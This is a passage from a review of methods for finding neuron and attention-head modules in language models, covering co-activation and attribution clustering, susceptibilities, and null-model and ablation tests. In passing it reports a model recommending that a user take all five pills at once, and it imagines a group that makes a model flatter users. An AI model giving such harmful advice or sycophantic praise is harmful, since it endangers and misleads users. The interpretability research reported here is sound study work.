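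The hubs are clearly important, but a hub that is present on every text is little help in explaining any particular behaviour. The hubs may be among the few coordinates with extreme values. Setting such a coordinate to zero could damage the model in general, which would explain the collapse even if no module were involved. Comparing the hubs with these outlier coordinates would test this.

The experiment closest to an undesired behaviour concerns hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. Zheng and colleagues took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and paired each with true and false answers. Probes on correlations distinguished true from false answers more accurately than the activation-based methods they tried, with gains of up to 9.7%. This shows that the correlations differ between true and false text. It doesn't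 show whether they can detect when a model produces a falsehood itself, because the models were reading answers that someone else had written. The probes also needed labelled answers, so this is a targeted search.

Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet looked for modularity in these networks. The obvious next step would be to cluster the average correlation table, preferably one built from MLP neurons, and test whether some modules differ between true and false answers.

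### How much of the gene recipe has been used?

None of these studies runs WGCNA itself or consensus non-negative matrix factorisation, a popular tool for single-cell gene data. Liu and colleagues come closest to the first, and Shafran and colleagues to the second. The studies use some steps of the gene recipe and skip others:

| Step | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Shafran and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
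|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise correlations to a power | No | No | No | No, keeps those above 0.9 |
| Count shared neighbours | No | No | No | No |
| Summarise each module with one number per input | No | Average activation | Row of $Y$ | No |
| Let a unit join several modules | No | No | Yes | Only across prompts |
| Ablate or amplify the modules | Single neurons only | No | Amplify | Both |

Skipping the soft threshold and topological overlap may do little harm, since both are meant to make noisy correlations from small samples usable, and activations are plentiful. A summary of each module's activity on each input would be more useful than those steps, because researchers could correlate it with a score for an undesired behaviour, as Langfelder and Horvath did with body weight in mice. Yu and colleagues already compute the numbers for this, but use them only to predict the kind of task.

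A factorisation that starts from random matrices can reach a different solution each time, which is a problem for both Shafran and colleagues and biologists. Consensus factorisation addresses this by running the factorisation many times, clustering the groups from all the runs and keeping those that recur. Applying it to activations would take more computing but no new theory, and would show which neuron groups depend on the starting point.

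## What modules appear when units are grouped by their effect on the output?

Two neurons can fire on the same texts even if only one of them affects the model's output. Suppose neurons A and B are equally active whenever a text ends in "an", but later layers use only what A writes to the residual stream. Their activations correlate perfectly, but only A has an attribution score well above zero. Conversely, neurons that affect the output on the same prompts can have weakly correlated activations, for example if one of them helps to choose verbs but also fires on thousands of unrelated texts.

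Grouping units by effect means replacing the activations in the table with attributions, which avoids both problems. Shilov and colleagues have done this on the largest scale so far.

### From attributions to communities

They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. On each prompt they scored every neuron at the last token by activation times gradient, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. That leaves at most 150 of about 430,000 neurons per prompt. They excluded the last two layers because the attributions there were spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt.

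The next step counts how often each pair of neurons appears in the same prompt's list. Raw counts favour popular neurons, which coincide often by chance, so the researchers convert each count into a z-score. A common approximation is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - n_i n_j / N}{\sqrt{n_i n_j / N}}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of prompts that list each neuron, $n_{ij}$ is the number that list both, and $N$ is the total. Two neurons that each appear on 10,000 of ten million prompts should coincide about 10 times by chance, so 40 coincidences give a z-score of 9.5. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts should coincide 100,000 times, and 101,000 coincidences give only 3.2. Shilov and colleagues keep a link if the pair coincides at least five times and has a z-score of at least 8, so the first pair would stay and the second would go.

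They then run the Leiden algorithm, but with a different score from modularity. It is called the Constant Potts Model:

$$\sum_c \left[ W_c - \gamma \, \frac{n_c (n_c - 1)}{2} \right]$$

Here $W_c$ is the total weight of the links inside group $c$, $n_c$ is its number of neurons and $\gamma$ is the resolution. Merging two groups raises the score only if the average link weight between them, counting missing links as zero, is greater than $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ therefore gives smaller, tighter groups. Modularity tends to merge small groups when the network is large, which would be a serious problem here because many of the groups have fewer than ten neurons.

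No single resolution suits every mechanism, so the researchers ran the algorithm at six values of the resolution parameter $\gamma$, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons.

### Testing the groups

The tests use a further ten million prompts. Each test ablates some neurons at the last token and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

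$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ is the original distribution over tokens $t$ and $q$ is the distribution after ablation. It is zero when nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the ablation cut its probability to 82%, and 0.7 means a cut to about half.

A group explains a prompt, within some set of the layers it spans, if it passes three tests:

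1. **Necessity.** Ablating the group's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. **Sufficiency.** Ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
3. **Layer necessity.** Ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

The third test is needed because any group will pass the sufficiency test if the model's prediction on a prompt barely depends on layers 5 to 8. Removing everything else in those layers then hardly changes the prediction. Even with all three tests, sufficiency is a modest claim, because the attention heads and the MLPs of all the other layers keep working.

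About one held-out prompt in ten has a group that passes. The share falls as the requirements get stricter:

| Largest group allowed | Layers a single group must explain | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used to build the groups as on the held-out prompts, so the groups were not simply overfitted. Pooling the resolutions made coverage much higher, since the best single $\gamma$ covered only 5.7%.

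A prompt counts as explained if any one of thousands of groups passes on any of its sets of layers, so some prompts could be explained by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons among groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers and the number of times each neuron appeared. In a separate run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The grouping therefore carries real information, but perhaps three percentage points of the coverage would appear even with shuffled groups of the same important neurons.

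### Does firing together predict mattering together?

The same one-million-prompt run gives a direct comparison between grouping by activity and grouping by effect. The researchers changed only the score that picks the top five neurons per layer and repeated everything else:

| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
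| Activation relative to the neuron's usual level | 2.5% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.9% |

Groups built from the most active neurons did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. This comparison somewhat favours attribution, because the tests measure effects on the output. Groups of neurons that fire together could still be a good guide to what a text is about, but co-activation probably won't reveal the cause of a behaviour.

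A unit's effect on the output can mean either when the unit matters or which way it pushes the output. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated write-up from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the two on 20 small networks with known mechanisms. The units are pieces of the weight matrices, each with an estimate of how necessary it is on a given input. Grouping pieces that are necessary on the same inputs recovered the true mechanisms almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 (a measure of agreement between two groupings, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical). Grouping pieces by how similarly they push the output scored −0.01.

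Mayner then compared shared need with two other gradient-based measures in a language model with 67 million parameters. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the model predicts "her". Ablating the groups based on shared need lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, while ablating the groups based on the other measures lowered it by 1.7 and 1.8. However, on a set of artificial networks where shared need carried no signal, similarity of output gradients recovered part of the true grouping, with an index of 0.36. Still, the evidence mostly supports counting which units matter on the same prompts, as Shilov and colleagues do.

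### Six neurons for "an"

The group that Shilov and colleagues study most closely makes Llama choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". It has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

That figure shows that the group rarely acts elsewhere, but not how many "an" prompts depend on it. The researchers therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original top word, which averaged 0.57, changed by an average of 0.42. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing.

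Keeping just the six neurons and the four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of only 0.053. Keeping just the four always-on ones gave 3.15, which is less damage than removing the six alone. This is probably because some of the other neurons in those layers push towards words that don't fit after "an", and they were removed too. The group hardly mattered for a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the familiar phrase is enough to predict "example".

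To see how the six neurons share the work, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the group passes and tried all 64 ways of keeping some of them, with the other neurons in the six layers removed:

| Neurons of the group that remain | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All but layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
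| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All but layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect on its own, yet the group works just as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It hides neurons from tests that examine one at a time. It also means that a module with a few members missing could look harmless under ablation, because the neurons left out still produce the effect.

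Other groups are much less redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copy names from earlier in the text, such as a filename mentioned two sentences before. Removing one neuron from layer 23 raised that group's divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the communities do

To describe the groups in bulk, the researchers took the 5,281 groups found at $\gamma = 256$ that explained at least ten held-out prompts. They gave GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, up to 100 prompts for each group, along with the predictions before and after ablation, and asked it to assign one label from a fixed list. The labels fall into eight classes:

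| Class | Example | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding down the word "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Addition | 3.7% | 2.9% |
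| Grammar | A vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Grammar groups are few, but they apply very widely. Some groups are more selective than their labels suggest. For example, the "each other" group raises the probability of "each" only where the phrase fits. A group of 42 neurons handles both explicit multiplication and the last step of a prime factorisation. With this group intact, the model predicts 47 after "799 = 17 x", but when the researchers ablated it, the model predicted 43.

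None of these classes is a misbehaviour, but misbehaviour had little chance to appear because the prompts included almost no conversations in which a model could flatter or deceive someone. A search over a general corpus also tends to miss rare behaviour. The list of labels has no entry for undesired behaviour, so a group that made the model praise whatever the user wrote would probably be labelled "common phrases".

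Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and that a small group may exist for a behaviour even if none was found. They also found that the groups depend on the data and the resolution. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one group, which could split up neurons that work together.

Their restriction to the last token may be the most serious limitation. *ADAG* found that, across 100 web documents, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

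### Keeping helpers and opponents apart

*ADAG* works on a small set of related prompts instead of a corpus, which lets it follow neurons at every position. It keeps the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. For each prompt, it then lists how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate next token.

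Two neurons are similar if both lists match. For each prompt that the two neurons share, the pipeline computes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input lists and $b$ of their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

The similarity is the average of $s$ over the shared prompts, and spectral clustering turns the similarities into groups. The harmonic mean is low if either $a$ or $b$ is low. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. The harmonic mean is zero if two neurons respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions.

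The score of Shilov and colleagues drops the sign of each attribution, so a neuron that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it can land in the same community, and the effects of ablating both may cancel out. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs inside ADAG's groups had opposite effects on every candidate token, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard method. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, ADAG separated a group that suppresses southern capitals. Ablating that group raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, while ablating the group for Dallas and Texas lowered it to 52.7%.

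The groups aren't sharply separated, though. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer units are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also have to choose the number of groups by hand.

*ADAG* includes one of the few cases in which researchers grouped neurons without labels and then changed an undesired behaviour, in this case dangerous medical advice, by acting on a group. In the original prompt, a user in a hurry complains about "ridiculous" advice and says they have five pills left and have forgotten which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers traced the neurons on about 150 reworded versions of this prompt, which differ greatly in how often they elicit the harmful advice, and clustered the neurons into 20 groups. They then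 zeroed or doubled each group's activations, generated 50 answers each time, and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful. Without any change, 28% of answers were judged harmful.

| Group (automatic label, shortened) | Neurons | Correlation with harmful answers across versions | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety redirect, triggered by "pills" | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
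| Triggered by "ridiculous" | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

For the first two groups, the correlations and the interventions agree. One group makes the model more careful, and the other makes it less so. Correlation alone would have given the wrong answer for the last two. Their negative correlations suggest that they protect the user, but zeroing them eliminated the harmful answers. The researchers think the largest group handles following instructions in general, so zeroing it would stop the model from doing much of what the user asks.

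The evidence that these groups matter is fairly strong, although zeroing the first group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. The search was only partly unsupervised, because every prompt came from a study of this particular failure.

### Grouping texts first

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) group the rows of the table before looking at the units. They apply this method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using a large collection of text. Each row is an example, consisting of a passage and the token that follows it. They represent each example by a vector, such as the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to all the model's weights. With this gradient, two examples are close if training on them would change the model in similar ways. They then cluster the vectors, and many of the resulting groups of examples have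 an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

For each group of examples, they then estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributes to predicting the right token, average over the examples and keep the features above a threshold. They do the same for the links between features. This produced thousands of unlabelled candidate circuits. Each group of examples gets its own circuit, so a feature can belong to any number of circuits.

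The circuits also showed that a group of similar texts can have more than one mechanism behind it, although clustering the texts alone would suggest a single module. In one group, "to" follows a word, as in "asked to". The model predicts this "to" in two ways, using one feature that is active on words that often take an infinitive and another that is active on the objects of verbs or prepositions. The group for numbered sequences combines features for counting upwards with features that copy the last number seen after the same word.

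Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an open problem. For the unsupervised part of their work, they give examples but no score comparable to the coverage figures for Llama. In their separate experiment on removing gender bias from a classifier, a person picks the features to remove.

They also tested the attribution estimate and found that a single gradient was accurate for most autoencoder features but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore average the gradient over ten steps between the ablated and the original activation, which takes more computation but is more accurate when the output changes nonlinearly with the activation. The Llama search uses a single gradient, so if the same is true of neurons, it could be least accurate in the earliest layers.

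### Do neurons specialise by kind of task?

Most of the Llama communities deal with single words and phrases. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, offer evidence of specialisation at a much broader level, though they use labelled tasks to find it. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they compute

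$$(z^{\text{original}} - z^{\text{alternative}}) \times \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

where the $z$ values are the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the task score with respect to the activation. Subtracting the second activation removes whatever the two prompts have in common, so a neuron that simply fires on arithmetic scores nothing unless the change of number affects it.

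The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative prompt and tested the model on every other task:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
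|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Clustering the tasks by how many neurons they share recovered the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the overlap might reflect words about people or objects. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents these words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its clusters separated language from the other domains, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

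This analysis clusters tasks and chooses neurons by task, so it doesn't show that a search without labels would find a "social reasoning" module. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differ from task to task. A method that assigns each neuron to one tight group might therefore return dozens of small modules instead of four big ones.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with much coarser units. Their units are blocks of weights, such as the matrix that computes one layer's attention queries, in three models of the Llama 2 family. For each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, they pruned the weights that mattered least for those questions and recorded how much of each block survived. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills each question needs, combined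 these skills with the pruning results into a network that links blocks used for the same skills, and ran the Louvain algorithm to find communities in it.

The blocks formed communities with different mixtures of skills, but the skills didn't group into the categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition, at any level of pruning. The researchers also fine-tuned (trained further) only the community of blocks associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights the most, but accuracy was not clearly higher than after fine-tuning a random set of blocks of the same size. Fine-tuning all the blocks gave the highest accuracy.

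The choice of unit could account for much of the disagreement, though the models and the quality of the skill labels also differ. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers, where each domain used largely different neurons. A weight matrix covers a whole layer, so it would mix all four domains. Bhandari and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence against using large blocks as units than against modules in general.

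### Grouping components by their response to data

Another way to define a component's effect is to ask how it would respond if the training data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. To measure it for an attention head $C$, they make many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring changes that keep the model's overall loss (its average prediction error) low, and hold all the other weights fixed. For a token $y$ in context $x$, the susceptibility is

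$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\, L(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w) \,\big]$$

where $L(w)$ is the overall loss with weights $w$ and $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on that one token. Suppose the changes that damage the head also make the token harder to predict. The susceptibility is then negative (once the head's average over all tokens has been subtracted), and the head helps to predict the token. A positive value means that the head works against it.

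The result is a table with tokens in context as rows and heads as columns, like a gene-expression table. Baker and colleagues built one for a three-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, then ran a principal component analysis on each layer. The first component was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out exactly the heads that earlier ablation studies had assigned to the induction circuit. The same happened in all four copies of the model, each trained from a different starting point.

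WGCNA would probably miss this structure. A uniform first component that explains 99% of the variation implies an average correlation of about 0.99 between heads, which is still 0.94 when raised to the sixth power, so all eight heads would end up in one module. The shared component has to be removed first. Recognising the second component as the induction circuit required knowing which heads belong to that circuit. The third component was harder to interpret. It gave positive weights to five heads, three of which help to close brackets.

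*Embryology of a Language Model* applies the same measurements to the same model during training. It compares tokens in context to cells, and their susceptibilities to gene expression. The researchers mapped the tokens at four points in training using UMAP, which biologists use to draw cells with similar gene expression close together. The map thickened as the induction circuit formed, because tokens that continue a repeated pattern moved away from the others.

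The map also showed a fin-shaped cluster that nobody had looked for. It contains spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces come before them. The model seems to count spaces, which would be useful for indented code. The researchers don't yet know how it does this, but suspect that many heads take part. They also caution that the fin may depend heavily on how their tokeniser splits text, and that UMAP can distort distances.

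In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced the map with a clustering algorithm and moved to Pythia-14M. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, removed the component shared by all heads, linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups of tokens with few links to tokens outside the group. This gave 510 clusters, such as exponents in algebra, words like "thus" and "therefore", and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of them matched an autoencoder feature from a larger Pythia model, and the clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

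These clusters, like the map, consist of tokens, but each cluster comes with a list of how strongly every head responds to it. That list would be a natural starting point for finding the heads responsible. Applying the method to neurons instead of heads would take a lot of compute, because it needs a separate round of random weight changes for every component, and even a fairly small model like Llama-3.1-8B has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

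## How can a real module be told from an artefact of clustering?

Clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any. In *Data clustering*, Jain (2009) ran the k-means algorithm on points scattered at random over a square, with the number of clusters set to three, and got three neat clusters. The same data can also have more than one sound grouping. Jain describes 16 animals recorded by 13 yes-or-no traits, which split into mammals and birds when appearance traits get more weight, and into predators and non-predators when activity traits do.

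For tracing behaviour, a module is worth having if its units do something together that a random group of units would not. Researchers can check this in four main ways, listed from weakest to strongest:

1. Repeat the clustering with other random seeds, texts and settings, and see whether the module comes back.
2. Run the same procedure on a null model, in which chance alone should produce any modules.
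3. Check whether the module's units still go together on texts that the clustering did not use.
4. Ablate the module and compare the damage with the damage from matched random groups.

### Stability across seeds, data and settings

Many clustering algorithms start from a random arrangement, so two runs on the same table can return different modules. To address this, Bhandari and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times on their network of weight blocks, counted how often each pair of blocks was in the same community, and clustered the counts to get a final grouping. A pair grouped together in 95 runs is much better supported than a pair grouped together in 55, but the final grouping can hide this difference, so the counts are worth reporting too.

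Clusters tend to become less stable as their number grows. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) tested this on neurons from the visual cortex of mice. The researchers described each neuron by numbers taken from a trained model, then used a standard algorithm to sort the neurons into between 5 and 60 clusters, changing only the random seed at each number of clusters. As the number of clusters grew, the results became extremely sensitive to the seed. Retraining the model that supplied the numbers made the clusters even less stable. This may also be a problem for language models, where useful groupings can contain thousands of modules.

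A module that vanishes under a new seed is probably noise, or its units sit on the border between two groups, but a module that survives may still be an artefact. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) examined consensus clustering, a method that biologists use to sort patients into disease subtypes. The method clusters many random subsamples of the data and selects the number of clusters that groups the same items together most consistently. On simulated data with only one cluster, the stability score kept improving as the number of clusters rose, so the method selected ten, the largest number tried. A version based on matrix factorisation selected two.

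Near-duplicate autoencoder features, or copies of one feature at several layers, will form the same tight module on every run. Getting the same module on every run can therefore rule out an accident of the clustering's starting point, but not an artefact that the data or the method produces every time.

### Null models

John and colleagues fixed the problem by simulating data with a single cluster and the same correlations between genes as the real data. They ran the whole procedure on the simulated data many times and counted how often it gave a stability score as good as the real one. Two of seven published datasets, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, showed no significant structure, though the original studies had reported seven subtypes in each. The lowest p-values for any number of clusters were 0.15 and 0.27. The data give little reason to believe in these subtypes, though the results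 don't prove them false.

The right null model depends on the kind of data. The simulated clusters were Gaussian, but neurons and autoencoder features are far from Gaussian, so they might score better than this null merely because their values have heavy tails. For networks, a common choice is to shuffle the links at random while keeping each node's number of links the same. *Local network growth* (2026), which studies how simple growth rules produce communities, uses this test. If the communities survive the shuffle, the number of links each node has is enough to explain them. The communities disappeared in every local growth model the paper examined.

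Each null model keeps some properties of the original and scrambles others:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it scrambles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired network | Each unit's number of links | Which units share a link |
| Shuffled activity | Each unit's firing rate | Which units fire together |
| Shuffled groups | Group sizes, layers, how often each unit appears | Which units share a group |
| Random groups of inputs | The number of input groups | Which inputs go together |
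| Random weights | The architecture and the text | Everything the network learned |

If a module beats a null model, the properties in the middle column cannot explain it on their own, but any other property still could. For example, shuffling each unit's activity across texts destroys every relationship between units, including the uninteresting case where two unconnected units respond to the same topic. Almost any module based on topic will therefore beat that null.

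Comparison with random groups can also show that an apparent module may be an artefact. Liu used the Louvain algorithm to search for communities among rare-token neurons in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It found an average of 1.8 communities among neurons that raise the probability of rare words, 1.9 among those that lower it, and 1.9 in random groups of neurons, so these counts are not evidence that rare-token neurons divide into two modules. The corresponding averages for the largest GPT-2 model were 2.3, 2.1 and 2.2.

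### Machine-written labels and random networks

People often believe a module is real because it has a readable label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such labels prove. They made networks that had learned nothing by replacing the trained weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the randomised models.

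Researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature from the texts that activated it. The same model then received texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest, which had 70 million.

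They also tested a control in which every token received fresh random noise as its input vector, even when a word was repeated. The scores fell to near chance, which suggests an explanation for the main result. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a language model can describe it correctly. Such features would reflect patterns already in the text, which the network only preserves.

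In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to more different tokens, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. Features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average label scores don't show that autoencoders have found learned computations, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

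Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version kept every feature's direction close to its random starting point throughout training. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge through its features, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. This is a concern for module discovery because it means an intervention test also failed to separate the two kinds of autoencoder. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

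These studies tested single features, but their findings probably apply to modules of features too. A module labelled "words about China" could appear even in a network with random weights, because the words about China would still be in the text. A researcher can check for this by running the whole search on such a network and seeing which kinds of module still appear. A module that appears only in the trained network is a product of training, but it may still have no effect on the output.

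### Held-out text

Testing a module on new text rules out modules that fit the quirks of one sample. The module preservation statistics from gene analysis work well for this, as long as the new data consist of whole texts that were not used to find the modules.

A module can fairly easily reappear in new text of the same kind, because a language model can supply millions of rows of activations. Masuda and colleagues note that networks of psychiatric symptoms reproduce poorly in new samples, probably in part because questionnaires measure symptoms imprecisely. Activations have no such measurement error, so a module's failure to reappear is hard to explain by noisy or scarce data. Reappearing is only weak evidence that a module is real, because an artefact with a lasting cause, such as a shared topic or the way the tokeniser splits words, will reappear too.

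Clustering again on a new kind of text is a harder test, and a failure is difficult to interpret. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, clustered the attention heads of the same models on artificial and natural text. The two groupings barely agreed, with an adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15, but modules from both kinds of text passed ablation tests. A module of heads, like the cholesterol genes, can therefore be real and still depend on the setting.

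### Ablation against matched controls

Unlike the tests so far, ablation can show that a module affects what the model does. But ablating almost anything causes some damage, so the damage has to be compared with a control, usually the ablation of a random group of the same size. Shilov and colleagues used this control when they tested the six neurons for "an".

A control should match a group's location as well as its size, because a group in a fragile part of the network may look important because of where it is. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$, which added a disturbance $\bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the coordinates of this disturbance, so that it had the same size and entered at the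 same place but no longer matched what the block had computed.

In MambaVision, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the real and shuffled ablations did nearly the same damage. In the smallest model, the difference in accuracy, averaged over blocks, was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In two attention-only classifiers, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect a block whose content matters. However, removing any single MambaVision block did little damage, which left less room for a difference.

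The same control could work for a module of neurons or heads in a language model. A researcher would add up the vectors that ablation removes from the stream, shuffle the coordinates of the sum and subtract the shuffled vector instead. Since a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest, shuffling could move large values to unusual places. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of random coordinates, which keeps every value's size and position.

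### Five tests on attention heads

Xu ran this kind of test on Bhalla and colleagues' clustering method, which is based on the Ising model. Xu clustered attention heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Pythia and OLMo are dense models, which use all their weights on every token. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, with 64 expert sub-networks in each layer and a router that decides which of them process each token.

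The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and record, for each head, the largest attention weight it gives to any one token. This measures how focused the head is, without assuming what it should focus on.
2. Mark the head as "on" for texts where this number is above its own median and "off" otherwise, so that every head is on half the time.
3. Fit the Ising model to these on-off states to estimate the direct link between each pair of heads.
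4. Divide the heads into 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 clusters, using the absolute strength of the links.
5. Choose one cluster, set its heads' outputs to zero, and do the same for five random sets of equally many heads.

Xu calls the last step closure. A module passes if removing it raises the loss and lowers both the model's accuracy and the score (logit) of the correct token, with at least one effect clearly outside the range for the random sets. The artificial texts contain repeated patterns that an induction head could continue.

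| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets | $z$, loss | $z$, accuracy | $z$, logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.853 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | Pass |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.435 | −0.121 ± 0.043 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | Pass |
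| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.050 | −0.236 ± 0.146 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.647 | −0.075 ± 0.105 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | Fail |

The neatest module was the group of five heads in OLMo's first layer. Removing all 16 heads in that layer raised the loss by 1.776, and removing only these five raised it slightly more. The 25 heads in Pythia were much more mixed and were spread over seven layers. Removing them raised the loss 72% as much as removing all 56 heads in those layers, so the cluster was better than a random set of heads but hardly a circuit.

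### A module that beat its null and failed

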